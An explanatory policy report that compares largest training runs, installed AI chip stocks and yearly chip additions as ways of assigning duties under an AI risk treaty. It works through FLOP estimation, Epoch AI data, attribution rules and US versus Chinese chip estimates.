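# Largest training runs, installed AI chips and yearly chip additions as measures of national AI risk

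## What do the three measures count, and how are they connected?

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need large numbers of specialised computer chips, first to train a model by adjusting its internal numbers as it processes data, and later to run it for users. Researchers call the computing power used for this compute, and often treat it as a rough gauge of a company's or country's progress in AI. A treaty on the dangers of AI could also use compute to give heavier duties to the states that contribute more to the danger. Three possible measures for each state are the compute used in its largest training run, the number of AI chips installed there, and the number of chips it adds each year.

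The choice of measure determines which states carry the duties. One state might have a single large laboratory that has trained the world's biggest model, another might hold the most chips but rent most of them out, and a third might hold few chips but be buying them faster than any other state. Each would rank first on one measure and could rank far lower on the other two. Where a country ranks will influence which measure its negotiators consider fair.

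International proposals for governing compute are still conceptual or in early negotiation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical means of enforcing such rules. Some proposals would not require ranking states. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a single worldwide limit on the compute used to develop any AI system. Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, argue instead for a binding treaty with tiered obligations, modeled partly on climate accords, which would require sorting states if the tiers applied to them.

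### Where the idea of unequal duties comes from

Environmental lawyers know the idea as common but differentiated responsibilities. Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) derives it from states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation". It says developed countries should bear more because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. Article 3 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which states negotiated in parallel, adds "respective capabilities" to the phrase and asks developed countries to take the lead, but doesn't mention contributions (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). According to Rajamani's *Untangling the Gordian knot* (2026), everyone accepted that more capable states should do more, but whether past emissions also counted remained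 in dispute for three decades. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said in an advisory opinion that past emissions do count, alongside current emissions, capabilities and national circumstances.

An AI treaty could assign countries different duties based on how much they contribute to the problem or how much they can do about it. A large stock of chips would justify greater duties on both grounds, because a country with more chips can do more harm and also has more chips to switch off.

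Climate law offers no ready formula, though. The UNFCCC and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol listed developed countries in annexes. Rajamani points out that states put themselves on those lists, which broadly matched the membership at the time of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The 2015 Paris Agreement has no such list. States also spent thirty years discussing how to calculate each country's contribution to the common effort and agreed on little, even though they could measure tonnes of greenhouse gas, whose link to harm is much better understood than the link between any measure of computing and harm.

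### What each measure counts

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control, whether because people misuse AI or because an AI system acts against its overseers. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so all three measures count an input to AI instead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as technical inputs to AI. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but compute requires chips, which are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers. Advanced AI needs enough chips to fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power. Outsiders therefore have some chance of finding and counting them.

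A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total work in a computing job is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100: running continuously at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, the chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Counts usually cover data-centre chips and leave out the graphics cards in gaming computers. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, with the same rated speed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the notes to a dataset from the research group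 Epoch AI, bases the conversion on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. Amazon's Trainium2 then counts as about two thirds of an H100e and an A100 as a little under one third. The conversion ignores memory, so Nvidia's H200, with 141 gigabytes, counts the same as the H100, with 80, because their rated speeds are similar.

These units are enough to define the three measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Unit | Kind of quantity |
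|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | The greatest compute that went into any single model of the country's | FLOP | A record, set by one project |
| Installed stock | All the country's working AI chips | H100e | A holding at a given date |
| Annual additions | The AI chips that the country acquires in one year | H100e per year | A flow over a year |

Installed chips and yearly chip additions are totals, but the training-run measure counts only a country's largest run. Suppose country A has one developer with a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and country B has eight developers with runs of 3 × 10^26 each. A scores higher, although B's developers used almost five times as much compute in total. Similarly, if several states joined the treaty as one party, their stocks and additions would add up, but their training-run score would be the largest of the national ones. A country whose leading laboratory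 closed would also keep its training-run score indefinitely, unless the treaty counted only runs from the last year or two. Its stock would shrink as chips wore out, and its additions could drop to nothing within a year.

The measures also cover different work. Installed stock counts every chip, whether it is used for training, experiments or answering users' questions. Heim and Koessler make this distinction when they separate legal thresholds on training from thresholds on merely possessing computing infrastructure, which can be used for both training and deployment.

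The largest run covers only training compute, and its size depends on where training is defined to begin and end. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer has a model generate 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for failed experiments and safety tests does not count. In distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, the compute that went into the parent model is also excluded.

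Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large run on general data. They estimate that later fine-tuning typically uses about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. On these figures, including fine-tuning would change the total very little. Including post-training would change it considerably for a developer that used a lot of compute for it. Post-training covers all training after pre-training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from trial and reward.

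### From chips to a training run

Multiplication connects a training run to the chips that perform it:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a workload achieves. It stays well below 100% in practice, partly because chips wait for data and for one another. The Commission's guidelines give the same formula as C = N × L × H × U, where L is the time in seconds and H is the rated speed.

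Take 100,000 H100s that train one model for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Each has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and 90 days are 7,776,000 seconds. The run therefore comes to

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

An error in any factor causes the same percentage error in the result. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the same chips would perform 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

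The number format matters more. The H100's speed of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit arithmetic. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, notes that halving the precision typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. The Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision. A developer that switched to 8-bit arithmetic and kept up 35% utilisation would therefore record about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days on the same chips. Epoch bases its H100e unit on the 8-bit speed. Anyone converting a stock in H100e into a possible run in FLOP has to know which format the developer would use, or the result could be wrong by a factor of two.

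Training compute can also be estimated without knowing anything about the chips. For many language models, it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's internal numbers and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. One model in the Commission's guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Joint Research Centre compared this method with hardware-based estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission asks developers for a figure they believe is accurate to within 30%. Errors of this size will not move a country up an order of magnitude, but they could easily reverse the order of two countries with similar records.

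The formula also shows that the size of the largest run is only loosely tied to the stock of chips. A country with a million H100s could carry out the run above on a tenth of its chips in a quarter of a year, using about 2.5% of the computation its whole stock can do in twelve months. It could also complete a run ten times as large in the same time by putting every chip into one job, if its engineers could make so many chips work together. The stock therefore limits how large a run can be in a given period, and the country chooses how much of that capacity to use. A country with a smaller stock could still complete the same run, but more slowly. With 10,000 H100s, it would take 900 days. The time a state would need to complete a run of a given size with the chips it holds is its breakout time.

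### From yearly additions to the stock

Stock and additions have a tighter connection, the one between a bank balance and the year's deposits:

this year's stock = last year's stock − retirements + additions

Retirements here have to include chips that are resold abroad, as well as those that fail or that their owners switch off. You et al. estimate sales, and buyers need time to install chips, so additions based on sales data count chips somewhat before they are in use.

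Suppose a country starts with no chips, adds 1 unit (say, 100,000 H100e) in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 6.25 in the third, and retires none. Its stock is then 9.75 units, and the third year's additions make up 64% of it. A longer history would barely change this share, because when additions multiply by a constant factor g every year, the newest year's share settles at 1 − 1/g, which is 60% for a factor of 2.5. If additions were flat and chips lasted four years, the share would be 25%.

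A factor of 2.5 is plausible. You and colleagues report that Nvidia's revenue from AI computing was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023, then grew by a factor of 3.4 to $38.9 billion the next year and by a factor of 2.6 to $102.3 billion the year after.

While growth is this fast, most of the stock was added in the past year. If growth is also equal everywhere, the two measures give nearly the same comparison between countries, because a country that buys half as much as its rival every year has half the additions and half the stock. The measures diverge when one country's growth changes. In the following invented case, countries A and B start alike, but from the third year B's purchases stay at 2.5 units, perhaps because of an export ban or a shortage of electricity.

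| Year | A: additions | A: stock | B: additions | B: stock | B's additions as share of A's | B's stock as share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.25 | 9.75 | 2.5 | 6 | 40% | 62% |
| 4 | 15.6 | 25.4 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 16% | 33% |

B's additions drop to 40% of A's in the first year of the slowdown, when its stock is still 62% of A's. A treaty that counted additions would lighten B's duties early, although B still has all its earlier chips and is buying more. But it would impose heavy duties on a late starter that suddenly bought many chips, while its stock was still small.

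Retirements would change this picture only slightly for A. You et al. estimate that a chip probably lasts three to six years and, for simplicity, do not model retirements. If chips lasted exactly three years, then in year 4 A would lose 1 of its 25.4 units (4%) and B would lose 1 of its 8.5 (12%). Leaving out retirements therefore overstates the holdings of stalled countries more than those of growing ones.

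AI also differs from climate change because chips have a short life. The court's opinion cites a figure that attributes 57% of carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 to developed countries, and much of that gas is still in the air. A country's chip purchases drop out of its stock within about six years, so a dispute over historical responsibility would cover a much shorter period. Of the three measures, only the largest training run would keep counting an old event, and only if the treaty sets no time limit.

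### Which country gets the credit?

None of these quantities belongs to a country until somebody applies an attribution rule, the rule that credits a chip or a run to a state. There are three main options:

- Location: the credit goes to the country where the chips stand.
- Owner: it goes to the home country of the company that owns the chips.
- Developer or user: it goes to the home country of whoever trains the model or uses the chips.

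The answers can differ because many developers rent their chips. You et al. estimate that two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips for the AI developer Anthropic in January 2026. Amazon owns those chips and Anthropic uses them, but both companies are American and both sites are in the United States, so the chips count toward the United States under every rule.

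A Canadian developer could train a model on 50,000 H100s that belong to a Japanese cloud company and are housed in a Norwegian data centre. The run and its chips would count as Norway's by location, Japan's by ownership and Canada's by the developer's home country. Canada might then hold a training record without having a single large data centre. A country's stock of chips therefore limits its largest run only if the same rule is used for both and credits the run and its chips to the same country. Published estimates of national chip holdings already differ depending on which rule they use.

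Each rule also needs provisions for ambiguous cases. If customers from five countries share one data centre, the user rule must specify how to divide the chips among them, presumably by hours of use. The owner rule must specify whether a subsidiary or its parent company counts as the owner, and the location rule must specify how to split a training run that spans data centres on two sides of a border.

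Which government can impose a duty depends largely on what the duty is. Norway's government can send inspectors into the building, Canada's can order the developer to test its model before release, and Japan's can require the cloud company to report on its customers. Such reports could be informative. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers already have access to most of the non-confidential information they would need to distinguish large-scale training from other work and to work out how much compute a customer has used.

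## How large are each country's largest training runs?

Few leading developers publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it from whatever details come out. Most of the figures in circulation come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch uses the developer's reported figure when there is one. Otherwise, its analysts estimate the compute by counting the operations, working from the chips used, or inferring it from the model's test scores.

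### How outsiders estimate a run

Counting the operations requires the size of the model and the amount of training data. For each token a language model reads in training, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP. That makes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and token, which gives the formula from the previous section, 6 × parameters × tokens. *Estimation*, the notes to Epoch AI's database, says that Epoch prefers this method when it has the inputs, because working from chips usually requires a guess about utilisation.

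Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is an easy case because Moonshot published both inputs. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only a small part of the network. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, gives 1 trillion parameters in total, 32 billion of them active for any one token, and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training data. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so the estimate takes two steps:

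1. Compute per token: 6 × (32 × 10^9) = 1.92 × 10^11 FLOP
2. Compute for the run: (1.92 × 10^11) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who used the total parameter count by mistake would get 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 31 times too much.

The formula leaves out post-training. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3, an open model from another Chinese developer, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek made by post-training V3, at 4.0 × 10^24. If post-training explains the whole difference, it added about 18%, more than the 14% that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 as their largest case outside robotics.

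The second method starts from the chips and the training time. OpenAI wrote that its 2020 image model, ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100, spread over many chips. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 performs 125 trillion FLOP per second, and 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as the typical range of utilisation for large runs, but assumes 15% to 35% when it estimates what Chinese developers such as Z.ai spend on training. On Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, a run the size of Kimi K2's would take 2.4 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation and 5.6 million at 15%. An analyst who knew the exact chip-hours but not the utilisation could therefore be wrong about the FLOP by a factor of more than two.

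Sometimes a run's compute can be estimated only from its cost. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for chips. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI concludes that the run used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For the French model Mistral Large, Epoch combined the reported training cost with a cloud company's prices.

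The third method estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, without any information about its training. For each benchmark (a standard test), Epoch's analysts fit a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute they know. They use these curves to estimate a model's unknown compute from its score on each benchmark, then take the median of the estimates. To check the method, they left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimates were too high for all three Chinese models tested this way, by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2.

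A model trained with better methods scores higher for the same compute, so curves that infer compute from benchmark scores overestimate how much its developer used. Moonshot says on its Kimi site that Kimi K3, its 2026 model, turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, so curves fitted to models like K2 would overestimate K3's training compute by about that factor. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. Treaty negotiators would also have reason to avoid the method if they chose compute because they did not trust benchmarks to measure danger, since it would make the treaty depend on benchmark scores again.

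Epoch attaches one of three labels to its figures, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval:

| Label | Possible error | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | The developer reports compute, or all the inputs for it |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | Analysts have only credible ranges for the main inputs |

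Epoch's confidence label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than its label indicates. Epoch also sometimes applies the labels inconsistently. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate in its notes but labels the model "likely" in its table.

These errors are large enough to affect a ranking of countries. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, has a speculative estimate of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has one of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The American run looks 33 times as large, but if the two errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 12% chance that Alibaba's run was larger. That percentage is rough because labels such as "speculative" are broad categories.

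### The largest known runs, 2023 to 2025

The table credits each run to its developer's home country, as Epoch does. France is the third country because its developer Mistral AI has at least one usable estimate in every year.

| Year | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5.0 × 10^25 | DeepSeek LLM 67B: 8.0 × 10^23, a minimum for the country | Mixtral 8x7B: 7.7 × 10^23 (speculative) |
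| 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B: 3.8 × 10^25 | GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25 (from benchmarks) | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 (likely) |
| 2025 | Grok 4: 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | Mistral Small 3: 1.2 × 10^24, a minimum for the country |

China's largest training run was estimated at under 2% of the size of America's in 2023, 95% in 2024 and 3% in 2025. Neither country's AI industry changed that fast, and much of the variation comes from which developers happened to leave enough information to estimate the size of their runs.

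The 2024 figure for China depends on how much indirect evidence one accepts. Epoch AI inferred the compute for GLM-4-Plus, a closed model from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), from benchmark scores, a method that overestimated all three Chinese models in Epoch's own test. Doubao-pro, a closed model from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, is a safer choice for the Chinese record because Epoch calculated its compute from parameters and data. That estimate is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 66% of the American figure. If one trusts only open models, the record is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 21% of the American figure. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used less than half as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B and about a seventh as much as Doubao-pro.

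I would not read much into the apparent decline in China's runs from 2024 to 2025 either.

Epoch has no training compute estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, a closed model from January 2025, and its estimate for Qwen3-Max, the 2025 record, could be off by a factor of 31.

American figures have similar problems. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, so a treaty that gave each listed country full credit would have put the two level in 2023. Without Gemini, the American record for that year would be GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25. Two of Epoch's lists also disagree with each other. One puts xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about level, at 3.5 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^26. The other puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, about seven times its figure for GPT-4.5, which it estimates from benchmark scores at 6.4 × 10^25.

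France's largest known training run in 2025 was 94% smaller than its largest in 2024. Epoch has no compute estimate for Mistral Medium 3, which Mistral AI released in May 2025, so the 2025 figure comes from a small open model. A treaty that relied on this table would reduce France's obligations because of a missing estimate. A single project can also greatly raise a country's figure, as in Saudi Arabia, where Epoch estimates that the state oil company Aramco used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Metabrain, about half its estimate for GPT-4.

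### How fast the runs have grown

Single records vary too much to show a trend, so Epoch AI looked at groups of models in January 2025. Its analysts counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had headquarters in China, and put all other models, American or not, in a second group. They kept the models that ranked among the ten largest in their group at release, then narrowed these to language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. For 11 important models without published details, including GPT-4o, the analysts used estimates from benchmarks. These estimates barely changed the results.

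They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute in each group and allowed the line to bend once. The Chinese line bends in October 2021, after which compute grew by a factor of 2.9 a year. The line for the other countries has no bend, and their compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year.

Both rates depend on choices about method:

| Choice | China, growth per year | Elsewhere, growth per year | Gap widens per year by |
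|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's preferred fit | 2.9× | 4.8× | 66% |
| Only the single largest model at any time | 3.1× | 4.2× | 35% |
| The fit with the best score on a standard statistical criterion | 3.5× | 4.3× | 23% |

The Chinese runs fall further behind in every version, but at very different rates. Over five years, a gap that widens by 66% a year grows twelvefold, while one that widens by 23% a year nearly triples. Epoch warns that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse, although it thinks the problem is limited among the largest ones.

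Epoch's analysis also gives a steadier estimate of the gap at the end of 2024. Growing 2.9 times a year, Chinese developers' runs would have needed about two years to reach the other group's trend, which implies that they were about 12% as large. The faster Chinese rate implies about 15%. The single-record table gives 95% for the same year. A treaty could use Epoch's method and average each country's ten largest runs, which would make one unusual or badly estimated model matter much less, but few countries have ten large runs.

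### What outsiders can still see in 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, fourteen months after its release. Epoch estimates that compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace had continued after Grok 4, the largest run by then would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than six times Epoch's figure for Grok 4. Nobody outside the companies can say whether it did. Epoch's table has no compute figure for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. Its figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is speculative and lower than its figure for the older GPT-4.5.

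Compute figures were already missing for many earlier models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable new base models from 2023 and has compute figures for only 44 of them. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 models that had certainly passed 10^23 FLOP and 94 more that probably had. The missing figures now include those for the largest runs, which matter most to this measure.

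Chinese developers of open models still publish enough for an estimate. DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 series, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters for the larger model, V4-Pro. *Data Story*, an analysis by the data-labelling company Kili Technology, puts V4-Pro's training data at 33 trillion tokens. With these figures, the formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, almost three times as much as for V3 but less than half of the 2023 estimate for GPT-4.

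Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, is larger. Its model page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, so each training token takes about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP. Pre-training would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP with as much data as K2, or 2.1 × 10^25 with as much as V4-Pro. To match the estimate for Grok 4, Moonshot would have needed about 800 trillion tokens, 24 times as many as DeepSeek used. Post-training would add to these figures, perhaps substantially. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot ran K3's reinforcement learning in 51 million simulated computers.

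Outsiders have mostly rumours about the size of the newest American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), repeats one that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. Even if that is right, its training compute is hard to estimate, because models differ in the share of parameters active for each token. The share is about 3% in V4-Pro and 16% in Meta's Llama 4 Scout. With shares in that range, a 10-trillion-parameter model trained on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens could have taken anywhere from 6 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the amount of data used for Mythos is also unknown. The size of China's largest training run may soon be just as uncertain. Entrepreneur's *From TikTok to Frontier AI* describes a ByteDance model, still in training, that may also reach 10 trillion parameters.

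### What a treaty loses when developers stay silent

A treaty that relied on public estimates would have good figures only for the developers that publish the most. DeepSeek publishes enough for anyone to calculate the size of its training run to within a small factor. American developers have disclosed too little to update their country's record, which has not changed since July 2025. The resulting error favours the United States, but it would favour any country whose leading developers stopped publishing, so governments would have a reason to encourage them to stop.

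Public estimates also arrive late, because Epoch can list only models the public knows about, and developers announce a model some time after they finish training it. Epoch thinks the public probably learns of the largest models of any period. But a company that trained a record-breaking model and kept it for internal use would add nothing to its country's score, however dangerous the model was.

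Uncertainty in these estimates also makes thresholds harder to apply. Suppose heavier duties began at 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for Grok 3 is well above that, at 3.5 × 10^26, but given the error that Epoch's "likely" label allows, there is nearly a one in five chance that the true figure is below the threshold. A government in that position could reasonably contest its duties, and xAI would have to release its records to settle the dispute.

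The treaty would therefore have to require states to collect the figures from their developers and report them. Developers can calculate them accurately enough. The European Commission asks for figures accurate to within 30%, while Epoch's most confident estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three. But many developers treat the size of their models and datasets as trade secrets, and other governments would want a way to check figures they could not reproduce from public information.

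## How many AI chips does each country hold, and how many does it add each year?

A developer can keep the size of a training run secret, but the chips it needs leave records when companies sell, ship and install them. Most public estimates of who holds these chips come from Epoch AI, as do the figures for training runs. Its analysts use records of chip sales, company purchases and customs declarations, along with a list of known data centres. Every estimate that separates countries gives the United States around 70% of the world's capacity or more. Estimates for China range from just over 5% to 15%. If a state's duties rose in proportion to its share, China's duties could be nearly three times as large under the highest estimate as under the lowest.

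### Four ways to count chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales of AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's AI computing revenue among chip models with the help of the company's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. If a chip sells for $25,000 and brings in $10 billion, for example, Nvidia has sold 400,000 of them. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and those for Nvidia are the most reliable because it discloses the most. Sales figures alone give only a world total because they don't include the country where the chips end up.

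Epoch estimates who owns the chips by dividing those sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that provides them, and does not track where the chips are. It also does not list most countries separately. The biggest American companies appear by name and Chinese customers have their own category, but a French or Emirati buyer falls under "Other". That category is sizeable, since Nvidia made about 15% of its AI sales in 2025 to what it calls sovereign AI projects, supported by governments outside the United States.

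Customs records show which country a chip entered, regardless of who owns it. The estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records with domestic production figures, because a chip that stays in the country where it was made never crosses a border. But customs codes do not separate AI chips from other computer equipment. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* tracks three codes that include AI servers and processors. American imports under those codes fell from about $82 billion in 2022 to $74 billion in 2023, even though the world's additions of AI chips grew about sixfold that year.

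Countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025, the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under one of the three codes, while Taiwan recorded only $3.9 billion of exports. The totals for all three codes almost matched, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion, so the two countries probably put the same machines under different codes. Some chips also cross several borders. Mexico imports equipment under these codes and exports it to the United States, so adding up every country's imports would count some of it twice.

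The last method is a census of clusters, which are groups of AI chips that can work together. Epoch AI's analysts search company announcements and press reports for clusters and record each one's chips, owner and location. In May 2025, they found that about three-quarters of the listed computing performance was in the United States and 15% was in China. Unlike a sales record, a census can show that a chip is running. But the Federal Reserve notes that the list covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of world capacity, and it treats the Chinese entries as a lower bound.

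| Method | Credits a chip to | United States | China | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | No country | None | None | Where the chips went |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | The owner's home country | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips, and where chips are |
| Customs and domestic production, 2022 to mid-2026 | The country it enters | 72% | About 10% | AI chips share codes with other equipment |
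| Census, May 2025 | The country where the cluster stands | About 75% | 15% | 80% to 90% of world capacity |

### How many chips the world holds

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The world therefore held about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3% of the stock, which implies a similar total of 22 million. These figures are rounded and subject to the uncertainty in the sales data. Google's own TPU chips make up almost 4 million H100e of its holdings (90% confidence interval: 3.1 to 4.5 million).

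The census total is much smaller. By July 2025, the clusters in the Federal Reserve's data could perform about 2.0 × 10^21 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing by the H100's 989 trillion gives 2.1 million H100e. If that was 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, the world total was between 10 and 21 million H100e. This range is consistent with a stock that reached 20 million later that year, but is too wide to confirm it.

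### Why the estimates for China differ

Epoch estimates that mainland Chinese companies acquired a little more than 1 million H100e of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips through official channels, just over 5% of the 20 million total. By that estimate, all of China's companies together own fewer H100e than any one of the leading American cloud companies.

It leaves out smuggled chips, for which Epoch's separate median estimate is 660,000 H100e, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates 2.8 million H100e. Two of the newsletter's writers worked independently, one adding up supplies and the other estimating how much compute Chinese models need, and got nearly the same number. They claim accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

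| What counts as China's | H100e | Share of a 20-million world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own legally | About 1.05 million | Just over 5% |
| Those plus smuggled chips | 1.7 million (range 1.3 to 2.7 million) | 9% (7% to 13%) |
| Those plus chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk's count) | 2.8 million | 14% |

The world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them, so adding them to China's holdings means subtracting them from another country's. Epoch also says that under its median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total, which implies a total closer to 2 million H100e, or 10% of the world's.

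That is the same share as in the customs estimate. Smuggling is the most likely reason that China's share is about twice as large in customs records as in ownership data. Customs records could include some smuggled chips, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch's published summary doesn't show how many smuggled chips the customs estimate includes.

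Part of the gap could also arise because the estimates count different companies' chips. Epoch's ownership estimate for China includes only one Chinese designer, Huawei. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (The Standard, 2026) gives figures from the market research firm IDC in which Huawei made 28% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and four other Chinese designers (Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon) together made 19%. An estimate of everything China makes itself would include those four designers' chips.

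The attribution rule makes little difference here, because Epoch thinks that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China. The different periods don't explain the gap between the estimates either. The customs estimate runs to June 2026, half a year longer than the ownership estimate, and China's share has been falling, so the longer period should have made China's share smaller in the customs estimate.

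The census figure of 15% is harder to defend. It describes May 2025, and companies received more than two-fifths of the year-end chip stock after that, if additions grew at the rate Epoch reports. The census also seems to cover Chinese clusters better than American ones. In July 2025, it listed 363,000 H100e in China, or 21% of the 1.7 million that China had at the end of the year, including smuggled chips. It listed 1.4 million in the United States, or about 10% of the year-end stock there. American holdings grew faster in those five months, so the real difference in coverage was smaller, but any better coverage of Chinese clusters inflates China's share.

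Users of the same census get different shares. The Federal Reserve's figures put China at 18% and the United States at 69% in July 2025. For May, they put the United States at about 66%, nine points below Epoch's own figure. The two institutions may have filtered or measured the clusters differently. Epoch's dataset records how certain each cluster is, whether it belongs in the standard analysis, and how fast its chips run at several levels of precision.

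### American chips at home and abroad

The American figures of 71%, 72% and about 75% measure different things, so they don't confirm one another. The 71% is the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, up from 63% in early 2024. Other American companies also own chips. At the end of 2025, xAI held about 3% of the world's chips, and Epoch thinks the cloud company CoreWeave probably held more than xAI. American owners therefore had at least 77%, or more than 15 million H100e.

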